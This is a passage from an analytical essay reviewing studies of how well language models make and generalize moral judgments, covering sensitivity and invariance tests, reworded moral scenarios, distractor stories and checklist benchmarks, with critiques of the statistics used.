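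The experiment also bears on Graff's complaint that networks learn from bare labels, whereas children hear explanations. DiSorbo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the scenarios it had trained on, and found a gap of 15.9 points after training on 50 explained answers, compared with 29.3 points after training on 303 bare answers. For Gemini, the bare answers worked slightly better (16.2 points against 21.9). So explanations can help a lot, but at least one model learned without them.

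### Training a model to be a utilitarian

An and Du tried to teach a model a whole ethical theory. They started with 680 dilemmas from MoralChoice, a public dataset. In each dilemma, someone has to choose between two acts, and neither is clearly better. In one, a soldier can kill or refuse to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again.

An and Du used Claude Sonnet 4 to label which act utilitarianism, deontology (which is about duties and prohibitions) and virtue ethics each favoured. In the soldier's case, its labels were killing for utilitarianism and refusing for the other two. An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, then used the first 119 for training and the last 50 for testing.

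A separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained for each theory. Each copy wrote four answers to each dilemma. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the act the theory favoured, lost 1 point for choosing the other act, and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory. Training then made higher-scoring answers more likely. The test prompts didn't mention any theory, so a change in a copy's choices had to come from the training.

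The utilitarian score on the test dilemmas rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics did not improve on the starting score of 0.586.

These scores are not accuracies. Let *s* be the share of dilemmas in which the model chooses the act that a theory favours. An and Du divide each theory's *s* by a constant τ, take the exponential, and divide the result by the sum for all three theories. This can greatly exaggerate small differences. For example, take τ = 0.1 and a model that agrees with virtue ethics 60% of the time and with each of the others 50% of the time. The score for virtue ethics is

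e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e⁵ + e⁵) = e ÷ (e + 2) ≈ 0.58,

and each of the others scores about 0.21. Those are nearly the scores that the model had before training. So what An and Du call a strong bias toward virtue ethics might have been a lead of only ten percentage points, if τ was 0.1.

The reported gains are also the largest that each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then declined, so a developer who had to decide when to stop without seeing the test results might have ended up with a worse model.

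The test dilemmas weren't very different from the training dilemmas either. Both came from the same dataset, and each described a short predicament with two possible acts. The test dilemmas were out-of-distribution by An and Du's definition, but so was Delphi's test set, as long as it shared no cases with the training set. A model could also have done quite well on deontology by favouring the first act, if the options stayed in their original order, because that act was the deontological choice about 75% of the time in the evaluation data.

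Even a perfect result on An and Du's test wouldn't be much evidence against McDowell. He could accept that a machine might apply utilitarianism to new cases, because utilitarianism is already a code. Applying it takes skill in predicting consequences, but the theory already specifies which consequences matter. McDowell denied that a code like this always gives the right verdict. The test can't check that claim, because its labels record Claude's judgments about what each theory recommends, not people's judgments about what is right.

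The gains may depend on how definite each theory's instructions are. Utilitarianism, which An and Du summarize as producing the most good, had the largest gain. They summarize deontology as performing the right action, which leaves open what the right action is, and virtue ethics as asking what kind of person one should be. Virtue ethics, the theory McDowell would have favored, had no gain. An and Du instead attribute this to the model's initial leaning toward virtue ethics, but a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement. With only one small model and three theories, I wouldn't put much weight on either explanation.

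### From novels to fables

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, made training and testing less alike. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to check that, as encoded, each dilemma let someone fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small Gemma 4 model then wrote competing arguments about each dilemma and judged which were best, and training rewarded the winning arguments. They hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better.

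They tested the trained model on three collections made by other researchers: the MoralChoice dilemmas, everyday requests for advice, and 709 fables where the model has to pick the right moral from five options. The trained model was more decisive. On the more ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy on the fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often. It also used "must" and "should" much more in its arguments. Apparently, training made the model argue more confidently about new cases without improving its judgment.

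The drop on the fables is small, and each fable has only one official moral, which a thoughtful reader might dispute. It is also unclear how new the fables were to the model. They are very different from the novels used in the final stage of training, but the earlier training on ordinary text probably included many of them, along with their morals. Even when a tester can check new cases against a few hundred training dilemmas, it is hard to check them against the rest of a language model's training data.

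## Thirty reworded scenarios: when a small edit should change the verdict

Testers often can't find out whether a particular case was in a language model's training data, but they can edit a case that probably was. In a *sensitivity test*, they make a small edit that changes a morally important detail, so the verdict should change too. A model that has only learned what people say about the original case will probably still give the original verdict.

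One such test was a response to an earlier result about GPT-3.5. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) took 464 short scenarios from five published papers, along with people's average ratings of how moral each act was. The acts ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. They showed GPT-3.5 another 16 scenarios with their ratings, then had it rate the 464. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's.

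Dillion and colleagues were cautious about this, calling it "just one anecdote". Their explanation was that moral judgments depend heavily on a few features, such as an agent who acts intentionally, some damage and a vulnerable victim, and that a language model may detect these easily. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't.

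They checked that GPT-3.5 hadn't memorized the scenarios. But a model can learn the usual verdict on stray kittens or cheating in exams without memorizing any particular sentence, and the checks don't test how it would judge a familiar-looking sentence with an unfamiliar meaning.

### One word, sometimes one letter

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded 30 of the 464 scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words. They had 374 people in the United States rate either the originals or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Participants were told that some behaviours might seem bizarre, that these were not errors, and that they should assume the behaviours had really happened.

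Four models got the same instructions and scenarios, along with some rated examples, ten times each. They were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model), Llama 3.1 70B (from Meta) and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model that Binz and colleagues trained further on about 10 million responses from people in 160 psychology experiments. They said CENTAUR could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

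These are the average ratings for six of the pairs:

| Original act | People | GPT-4o-mini | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 | "rightfully" | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Closing the lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in | −2.36 | −3.47 | "mosquito" | 1.22 | −3.28 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 | "shave" | 0.48 | −3.82 |
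| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner | 3.36 | 3.64 | "key" | −0.47 | 3.74 |
| Always paying off debts before buying things for oneself | 2.56 | 3.70 | "food for their children" | −0.32 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 | "rats" | 1.24 | −1.59 |

The first edit turned a campaign that people admired into one they mildly disapproved of, but GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly changed. When people write approvingly about campaigns to free prisoners, the prisoners are probably innocent in most cases. Those examples fit a rule that favours campaigning for prisoners as well as they fit one that favours campaigning for innocent prisoners, much as the first 500 even numbers fit both "add 2" and the strange pupil's rule. The word "rightfully" in the edited scenario makes the two rules about prisoners give different verdicts.

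In the lift scenario, people saw nothing wrong with shutting out a mosquito, but GPT-4o-mini rated this almost as harshly as shutting out the neighbour. The edited sentence still contains the word "elderly" and a closing door, so a system that looked for signs of a vulnerable victim would find them. Graff predicted that a care robot faced with gluten-free bread would make this sort of mistake.

Of the six pairs, the one about traps is the most encouraging for GPT-4o-mini. Its rating rose by 2.37 points, which was its largest change on any pair and in the right direction. But it still rated killing rats as wrong, while people thought it was fine.

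The edit moved people's average rating across zero in eight of the 30 pairs, and GPT-4o-mini's in none.

### What a high correlation leaves out

Schröder and colleagues summarize the results with correlations and the *mean shift*, which is how far the average rating moved, in either direction, between the two versions of a scenario.

| | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between its own ratings of the two versions | Mean shift |
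|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The almost perfect correlations on the original scenarios were very easy to get, because people's average ratings fell into two clumps. Good acts averaged between 2.4 and 3.4, and bad ones between about −2 and −3.5. A system that output +1 for every good act and −1 for every bad one would have had a correlation of 0.99 with these averages, even though it rated closing a lift door on a neighbour the same as shaking a baby until it nearly died.

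The reworded scenarios are harder, since their average ratings are spread between −1.9 and 3.0, with many near zero. A baseline that ignored the edits and used people's ratings of the originals as predictions would have a correlation of 0.54 with the new ratings. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 did no better than this baseline, and Llama and CENTAUR did only slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance with 30 scenarios.

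A correlation also ignores how large the ratings are. If people rate three acts −1, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −2, 2 and 4, the correlation is exactly 1, even though every rating is wrong and the last is off by two points. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found this problem in practice. They compared ratings of 60 situations by two OpenAI models, including the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used, with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

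The models also used few distinct scores for the 60 situations. One used only nine and the other 16, while people's average ratings took 57 different values. A model that gives two acts the same score misses the difference when people think one is much worse.

The exaggeration is the less serious fault for someone who wants to predict verdicts. A developer could compare a model's ratings with people's on familiar cases, work out how much to shrink the model's ratings, and apply the same correction to new cases. The exaggeration would also seldom matter to a user who only wants to know whether people would approve of an act. Shrinking the rating would not fix the error about the rightfully convicted prisoners, because GPT-4o-mini's rating had the wrong sign.

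### Wording or meaning

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize based on similar text rather than similar meaning. They think machine-learning theory gives no reason to expect anything else, because a model can be expected to do well only on inputs that resemble its training text. They also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input.

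The proof implies that models and people will disagree about some cases, but not that they will disagree about rats or prisoners. Language models do many things that no theorem guarantees, so the lack of a theoretical guarantee here is a reason to run the experiment rather than a prediction of its result.

The experiment itself supports the conclusion well for GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings of the two versions were nearly identical. It supports it much less well for Llama and CENTAUR, which shifted by more than half as much as people did. If only the wording mattered to them, replacing a word or two should have had little effect. (A large shift isn't good in itself, since a model that changed its rating after every edit would have one too, which is why testers also need edits that should change nothing.)

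The statistical evidence is also weaker for Llama and CENTAUR. The correlation between ratings of the original and reworded scenarios was lower for people than for either model, but neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for running several tests (the correlation was 0.54 for people and 0.80 for Llama). Schröder and colleagues also plotted each scenario's new rating against its original one and fitted straight lines. Separate lines for people and Llama fitted the data significantly better than a shared line (*p* = 0.007), and the same was true of people and CENTAUR (*p* = 0.003). These results are compatible because a correlation measures how tightly points cluster around a line, while the second test also takes into account the line's slope and height. Llama's and CENTAUR's agreement with people also fell significantly after the edits, as it did for the two GPT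 models.

CENTAUR's result is disappointing given what its makers said about it. Training on 10 million human responses seems to have made almost no difference here, since the Llama model it is based on did about as well. But those responses came from psychology experiments on many subjects, so this is weak evidence about what training on a similar number of moral verdicts would do.

A more obvious objection is that many of the reworded scenarios are absurd. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, a man blocks his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens. The right rating is unclear. People's ratings also spread more widely around their average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 for a typical reworded scenario, compared with about 1.6 for a typical original.

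This spread lowers the human agreement ceiling for anyone trying to predict one person's rating. It has little effect on predictions of the average, which is what Schröder and colleagues compared the models with. About 187 people rated each version, so chance would typically move an average by only 2.2 ÷ √187 ≈ 0.16 points. The averages for the reworded scenarios differ from one another by much more, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. A system that knew exactly what the whole population would say on average could therefore still have reached a correlation of about

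√(1 − 0.16² ÷ 1.3²) ≈ 0.99.

So noise in the human ratings can't explain correlations between 0.46 and 0.64. The absurdity of some scenarios doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's worst mistakes either. Of the eight scenarios where people's average rating crossed zero, only two are hard to picture, the one with the mosquito and one in which somebody "laid off" a squad of surrendering enemy troops. The others involve ordinary acts, such as looking for the key to someone else's briefcase or giving an old man a shave.

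People seem to have misread some of the wording too. They gave an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, which is hard to explain unless many of them read it as helping him across. If people sometimes read the sentence they expect, it is less strange that a model does the same, although GPT-4o-mini did it far more often.

The age of the models matters more. GPT-3.5 was nearly three years old when the paper appeared in August 2025, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model from 2024. The experiment shows that a model can match people closely on familiar scenarios and still miss how a one-word edit changes them, but it can't show that later and larger models have the same weakness.

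### Edits that people can follow

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), including several of the researchers behind the 2023 result, replied using newer models in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They wrote their own versions of 72 of the original scenarios. Their edits also changed the meaning, by varying how much help or harm an act caused, how vulnerable the other person was, and whether the agent acted intentionally. They collected ratings from 727 Americans and compared them with those of four models.

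| Model | Correlation, originals | Correlation, new versions | Typical error, originals | Typical error, new versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

(The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, in points on the scale from −4 to +4.) The correlations fell a little, and the average error didn't rise significantly. Even GPT-4o-mini, which had done badly on Schröder's edits, did well on these.

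This is good evidence that the models can rate sensible scenarios they are unlikely to have seen. How well it tests their sensitivity to edits depends on how much the edits changed people's ratings. A model that gives both versions the same rating will still be nearly right if the edit makes a bad act slightly worse, but it will be off by several points if the edit changes "wrongfully" to "rightfully". The most informative comparison would be between the change in a model's rating and the change in people's ratings for each pair.

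The typical errors also support Grizzard's warning about correlations. GPT-5's ratings of the originals had a correlation of 0.98 with people's but were typically about a point off. Dillion and colleagues rightly reply to studies of this kind that a statistically clear gap can be trivial. When they split their participants into two random halves, the halves' average ratings of a scenario differed by 0.23 points, which was also significantly more than zero. But GPT-5's typical error was several times larger than that difference.

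Dillion and colleagues also asked people how confusing each scenario was. Schröder's reworded versions averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals and 1.58 for Dillion and colleagues' own new versions. If people used the same seven-point scale as the models, 2.70 is still nearer to "perfectly clear" than to "extremely confusing". The four models' average error was 1.08 points larger on Schröder's reworded scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced the difference to 0.63, and also adjusting for how much people's ratings varied reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer significant.

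Dillion and colleagues infer that the models' poor results on these scenarios were probably due in large part to unstable human judgments. The data don't fully support that inference. With only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no remaining difference and also with one as large as before the adjustment. Adjusting for people's surprise and disagreement may also hide part of the models' failure, because an edit that gives a familiar sentence an unexpected meaning is likely to surprise people, divide them and cause errors in a model that relies on familiar patterns. Dillion and colleagues accept that their analysis doesn't exclude this.

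The figure of 1.08 combines results from GPT-5 and models as old as GPT-3.5, so GPT-5's own difference could be much smaller. Schröder's 30 pairs and their ratings have been public since August 2025, so a model from late 2026 may have been trained on them. New pairs would be a better test of such a model, with edits as drastic as the "rightfully" edit and situations as ordinary as the briefcase scenario.

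### What the tester asks for

Schröder and colleagues asked each model to rate the acts rather than predict how people would rate them, and the answers to those two questions can differ a lot. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 2.93 for people's ratings. Someone who treated the ten ratings as a sample of public opinion would wrongly conclude that nearly everyone agrees.

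Dillion and colleagues compared this method with asking a model directly what share of people would choose each point on the scale. When they asked GPT-5 for its own rating 500 times and treated the answers as if they came from different people, about 54% of the answers would have had to move to another point on the scale to match the human distribution. When they asked it to estimate the distribution directly, the figure was lower but still 27%. So at least some of the overconfidence that Russo and colleagues found on divisive dilemmas may come from asking the same question repeatedly.

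Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue more generally in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that tests underestimate models by asking for the wrong thing. An earlier benchmark had scored models' open-ended analyses of moral dilemmas against philosophers' lists of relevant considerations. Zhu and Lazar had the models write lists too. For 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89% of the philosophers' considerations, while its open-ended analyses had scored 71%. A model may therefore be able to list a prisoner's guilt as relevant but still omit it from an analysis, or perhaps fail to use it when giving a quick rating.

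That seems right as far as it goes, but the measure is easy to score well on. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86%, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a weak model can list most of the relevant considerations, listing them can't be the hard part. A sensitivity test is harder to pass just by listing considerations, because the model has to work out which one the edit changed and adjust its verdict accordingly.

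It would help if models could at least identify the cases they are likely to get wrong. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5 predicted quite accurately which scenarios people would find confusing (a correlation of 0.81), and that models made larger errors on the more confusing scenarios. But GPT-5's stated confidence in its ratings was almost unrelated to how far they were from people's ratings (a correlation of −0.02).

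## Unpublished vignettes and irrelevant details: when an edit should change nothing

Besides sensitivity tests, testers use *invariance tests*, where the edit changes nothing morally important, so the verdict should stay the same. For example, changing the colour of Annie's curtains shouldn't change the verdict on whether her robot may phone her son.

The tester has to decide that the color of the curtains doesn't matter, and that is a moral judgment too. If Annie hangs red curtains when she wants to be left alone, the color matters a good deal. So an invariance test is only as good as the tester's judgment about what is irrelevant in that particular case.

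In an early study from 2022, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman found that language models could score above people on ethics datasets and still make basic moral errors that people rarely make, according to *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025). Albrecht and colleagues could also reverse a model's verdict by rewording a case without changing its moral content. Researchers have since disagreed about how far later models share this weakness.

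### Twelve old cases and twelve new ones

Test cases usually come with the morally relevant details already picked out, often in words such as "steal" or "lie" that make their importance obvious. Kilov and colleagues wanted to test whether models can find those details themselves, an ability they call "moral sensitivity". Their use of the term is narrower than McDowell's, since a model can show this ability by listing the details, without having to act.

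The first experiment used 12 short cases, or vignettes, from published collections. One was the much-reprinted story of Heinz, whose dying wife needs a drug he can't afford. Six language models and 22 lay people listed up to five relevant features of each case they answered, divided 100 points among them by importance, gave reasons, recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. The researchers kept the best human answer to each vignette. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

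The second experiment started from unpublished stories. GPT-4o rewrote these to remove morally loaded words and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and a moral philosopher picked the best 12. In one of them, Ethan visits a home to see whether it would suit a rescued cat. The details include the weather, a passing train and Ethan's height, but also the family's three children, who are thin, wear clothes with small holes and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and the question is what else, if anything, he should do. A reader has to notice, without being told, that the children may need help.

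Kilov and colleagues report their results as differences in log-odds. If a model's estimate is *β* and the lay people's is 0, the model's answers should win a share 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*β*) of comparisons with theirs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's *β* for finding relevant features was 0.14 on the published cases and −0.35 on the new ones, which the formula converts to the figures in the table.

| Model | Wins against lay people, published cases | Wins against lay people, new cases |
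|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse than people at weighting the features of the new cases, but no model did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The effects are modest, since even Claude's list would win about two comparisons in five.

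The raters did not agree very strongly. On average, 73% of them sided with the majority, but only about eight raters judged each pair of answers to a vignette. If eight raters had chosen by coin toss, an average of 64% would have sided with the majority.

Professional philosophers also answered the new vignettes, and the 586 raters in this experiment did not significantly prefer their answers to the lay people's on any task. Perhaps lay people answer these vignettes as well as philosophers do, or perhaps the raters couldn't recognize a better answer, in which case their judgments of the models are also doubtful.

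The reversal is also hard to attribute to any one cause. The new cases were unpublished and had fewer loaded words and more irrelevant details. Different people wrote the human answers, and most of the raters now lived in Britain rather than North America. A cleaner experiment would give models the same case with and without the irrelevant details.

### A bad smell before the question

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, did this with emotional material. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. In one experiment they put a story before each dilemma from the MoralChoice dataset, joined the two with the word "Later", and measured the probability the model gave to the act that follows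 a moral rule.

In dilemmas with an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B assigned to the right act by more than 30 percentage points on average.

The stories' unpleasantness probably didn't cause most of that drop. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered Llama's probability, and in clear cases the largest gap between unpleasant and neutral stories for any model was a little over 10 points. So Llama would have lost most of the 30 points even after a neutral story about getting ready for work. A model this small may fail to process the question properly when about 900 characters of unrelated text come first. That is still a serious fault in a moral adviser, but it isn't much like a bad mood making a person callous.

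Shaw and colleagues' test on 500 situations from Delphi's Norm Bank provides better evidence of an emotional effect. Unpleasant stories raised the probability that Qwen3 4B gave to "It's wrong" by more than 20 points compared with no story, and by more than 15 compared with a neutral one.

GPT-4.1 was the only large model in the study. Its verdicts did not shift significantly on the Norm Bank situations or on 250 Reddit dilemmas, though unpleasant stories did significantly affect them in the clear MoralChoice cases. The 30-point figure therefore shows how bad the problem can get in a very small model, but is weak evidence about the models most people use.

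The models also had to answer the MoralChoice dilemmas immediately, in at most three tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Letting them reason first reduced the effect in clear cases but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen reasoned about what the user would be likely to do if they were in a bad mood, which was not the question it had been asked. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made Gemma 3 4B and Llama more sensitive to the stories.

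### Who tells the story, and how the model has to answer

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested larger models on 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?". They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to edit the posts, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or whether more information was needed. For a smaller sample of posts, they also changed how they asked for the verdict.

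| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A cue meant to persuade, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| The narrative voice | 24.3% |
| The model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the task | 22.5% |
| The model gets no instructions and replies freely | 55.0% |

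Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% as noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of the unedited posts. But these figures aren't comparable. A post counts towards the 8.3% if any of three runs gives a different verdict, whereas the models judged each edited post only once. Suppose a model gives its less usual verdict 10% of the time. Three runs will fail to agree

1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27%

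of the time, but a single new run will depart from the usual verdict only 10% of the time. Chance alone would therefore explain a good deal less than 8.3%, and the trivial edits probably did change a few per cent of verdicts. GPT-4.1's results suggest this even without the correction, since it changed 7.3% of its verdicts after trivial edits and disagreed with itself on only 3.9% of posts. Still, the effect is small.

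Retelling a post in another voice had a much larger effect, changing 24.3% of verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. But a sensible reader may discount a first-person post because the narrator is giving his own side of a quarrel, while the same facts in the third person seem to come from somebody neutral. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such rewriting can subtly change how deliberate an act seems or how distant the people seem from one another, so some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable.

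It is equally unclear how a model should treat persuasive cues. One man wrote that he had tried to nudge his girlfriend away from a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post was edited to end with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he had, three of the four blamed him. His action was the same in both versions, but someone so sure of himself will probably do it again, and a friend might well judge him more harshly for that. Whether the edit is irrelevant depends on whether the verdict is about his action or his character.

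When only the format of the answer changes, there is no such excuse for a different verdict, because the case is word for word the same. A model that blames a man when it gives its verdict first, and excuses him when it explains first, is responding to something that can't matter morally. Four models designed to reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

The figures for format probably exaggerate how often verdicts would change on ordinary posts. GPT-4.1 had sorted the posts into four blame categories, and the sample included equal numbers from each. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were the most stable. The 55% for free replies is especially hard to interpret. Another model had to sort the replies into the five categories, and two people who tried the same task agreed only 66% of the time. About a fifth of the free replies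 to unedited posts gave no verdict. A model that gives practical advice when it isn't asked to assign blame might still give the same verdict if asked for one.

### A thousand cases with noise

Some of the researchers behind the twelve new vignettes later reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write the 1,000 cases for a test called MORPH-1K. The cases cover concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in settings from the family to relations with outsiders. In one, the Patel family meets every New Year to share out the care of its elderly members. Anika wants to skip the ritual and pay an agency, partly because the ritual puts pressure on the same women every year.

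The researchers added noise by putting one of Shaw's stories before the case, inserting details such as a ticking clock and creaking chairs, or beginning with an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 itself, then listed the morally relevant features of each version.

The researchers compared the lists using an *embedding model*, without asking people or another chatbot to judge them. An embedding model turns each text into a long series of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two texts is 1 if their arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. For every feature on one list, the researchers found the most similar feature on the other, then averaged the similarities of these pairs.

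The models' average similarities ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content seemed to stay much the same. A far smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored close to or below the level for unrelated cases under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect at least severe failures.

It may not detect a small but disastrous one. Suppose a model lists ten features of Ethan's visit. After some noise, it lists the same nine features about the cat and the house but leaves out the hungry-looking children. If the nine have a similarity of 0.86 with their counterparts, and the closest match for the children scores only 0.60, the average is

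(9 × 0.86 + 0.60) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.83.

That is well within the range the eight models achieved, even though the model missed what mattered most. A stricter comparison would be with lists that a model produced on two separate occasions for the same unedited case.

MORPH-1K also gives models more help than the earlier tests did. Shaw and colleagues joined their stories to the MoralChoice dilemmas with the word "Later", as if each pair were one narrative. In MORPH-1K, the distracting story is followed by a request for the morally relevant features of "the following story", which is in effect an instruction to disregard what came before.

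The cases also make their moral questions explicit. GPT-5.4's instructions were to write scenarios with "a clear moral tension", and the Patel story ends by stating that Anika must decide whether respecting family structures is an obligation in itself or whether loyalty sometimes means revising them. Adding details about creaking chairs doesn't make that question harder to find. Nothing in Ethan's story draws attention to the children in this way. So the good results on MORPH-1K are evidence that current models can ignore irrelevant details around an obvious moral question, and weaker evidence that they can find one that nobody has pointed out.

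### The philosophers' checklists

A parallel dispute concerns how well models analyse a dilemma. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,000 dilemmas with checklists written by philosophers, each listing 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis. An automated judge checks which criteria a model's analysis meets. Even strong models scored only about 60% to 75%.

Zhu and Lazar responded to these scores by having models write their own checklists. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 included between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the philosophers' checklists contained. When checklists from 11 models were compared with the philosophers' on 100 dilemmas, 5,748 criteria appeared only in the models' checklists and 2,542 only in the philosophers'.

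They also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were unfairly demanding. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this standard and proposed more general versions of those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the proposals. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

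This complaint is partly fair, because an analysis shouldn't lose marks for making only one of two points that a criterion bundled together. But making a criterion more general usually makes it easier to meet, and here two of the models being tested selected which criteria to relax. On the new version, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. Zhu and Lazar take results like this as a sign that even small models can organize moral considerations well. It seems at least as likely that the relaxed checklist no longer separates good analyses from mediocre ones.

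A model can also cover all of the philosophers' points without knowing which details are relevant. A checklist that had all of their criteria and fifty irrelevant ones about the weather would get full marks for coverage. A test of moral sensitivity in Ethan's case should also check whether the model leaves out the passing train.

### Knowing what matters and using it

These results can all be correct, even though they seem to conflict. Llama 3.2 3B's checklists contained 81.2% of what was in the philosophers' checklists, yet its choices moved by more than 30 points after an unpleasant story. Evidently a model can list most of the relevant considerations while irrelevant ones still affect its choices.

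A verdict can change while the list of reasons for and against it stays the same. Suppose a model treats Annie's wish for privacy as worth 3 points against phoning her son and the danger to her health as worth 2.8 points in favour. The total is 0.2 against, so the robot should keep quiet. If a story about a foul smell adds 0.3 in favour of phoning, the verdict reverses, though privacy and danger are still the two things the model would list. A shift this small matters only when the considerations are nearly balanced, though a large one would matter even in a clear case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's findings are consistent with this, since edits most often changed a model's verdict on the posts where the model's own verdicts disagreed.

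The models also differ. Most of those Shaw and colleagues tested had about three or four billion parameters, whereas MORPH-1K used much larger models from 2026 and let them reason at length, so some of the improvement could be real progress. Researchers could tell more easily by asking the same current model for both a list and a verdict on every case, with and without noise, and checking whether the verdict changed when the list didn't.

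In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, a *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, including Josh May, define *moral performance* as producing morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence* as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. If adding a foul smell to a vignette changes a model's verdict, the verdict did not rest on relevant considerations alone. Even when a model lists good considerations, it may not have used them to reach its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of their 69 evaluations investigated whether a model's verdicts were really based on its justifications.

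### Stable and wrong

If two versions of a case are morally the same and have one right answer, a model that gives them different verdicts is wrong about at least one. A model that changes its verdict on 24% of such pairs must therefore be wrong on at least 12% of all the individual cases. A model that never changes its verdict could have any error rate from 0 to 100%, so consistency alone is not evidence that its verdicts are correct.

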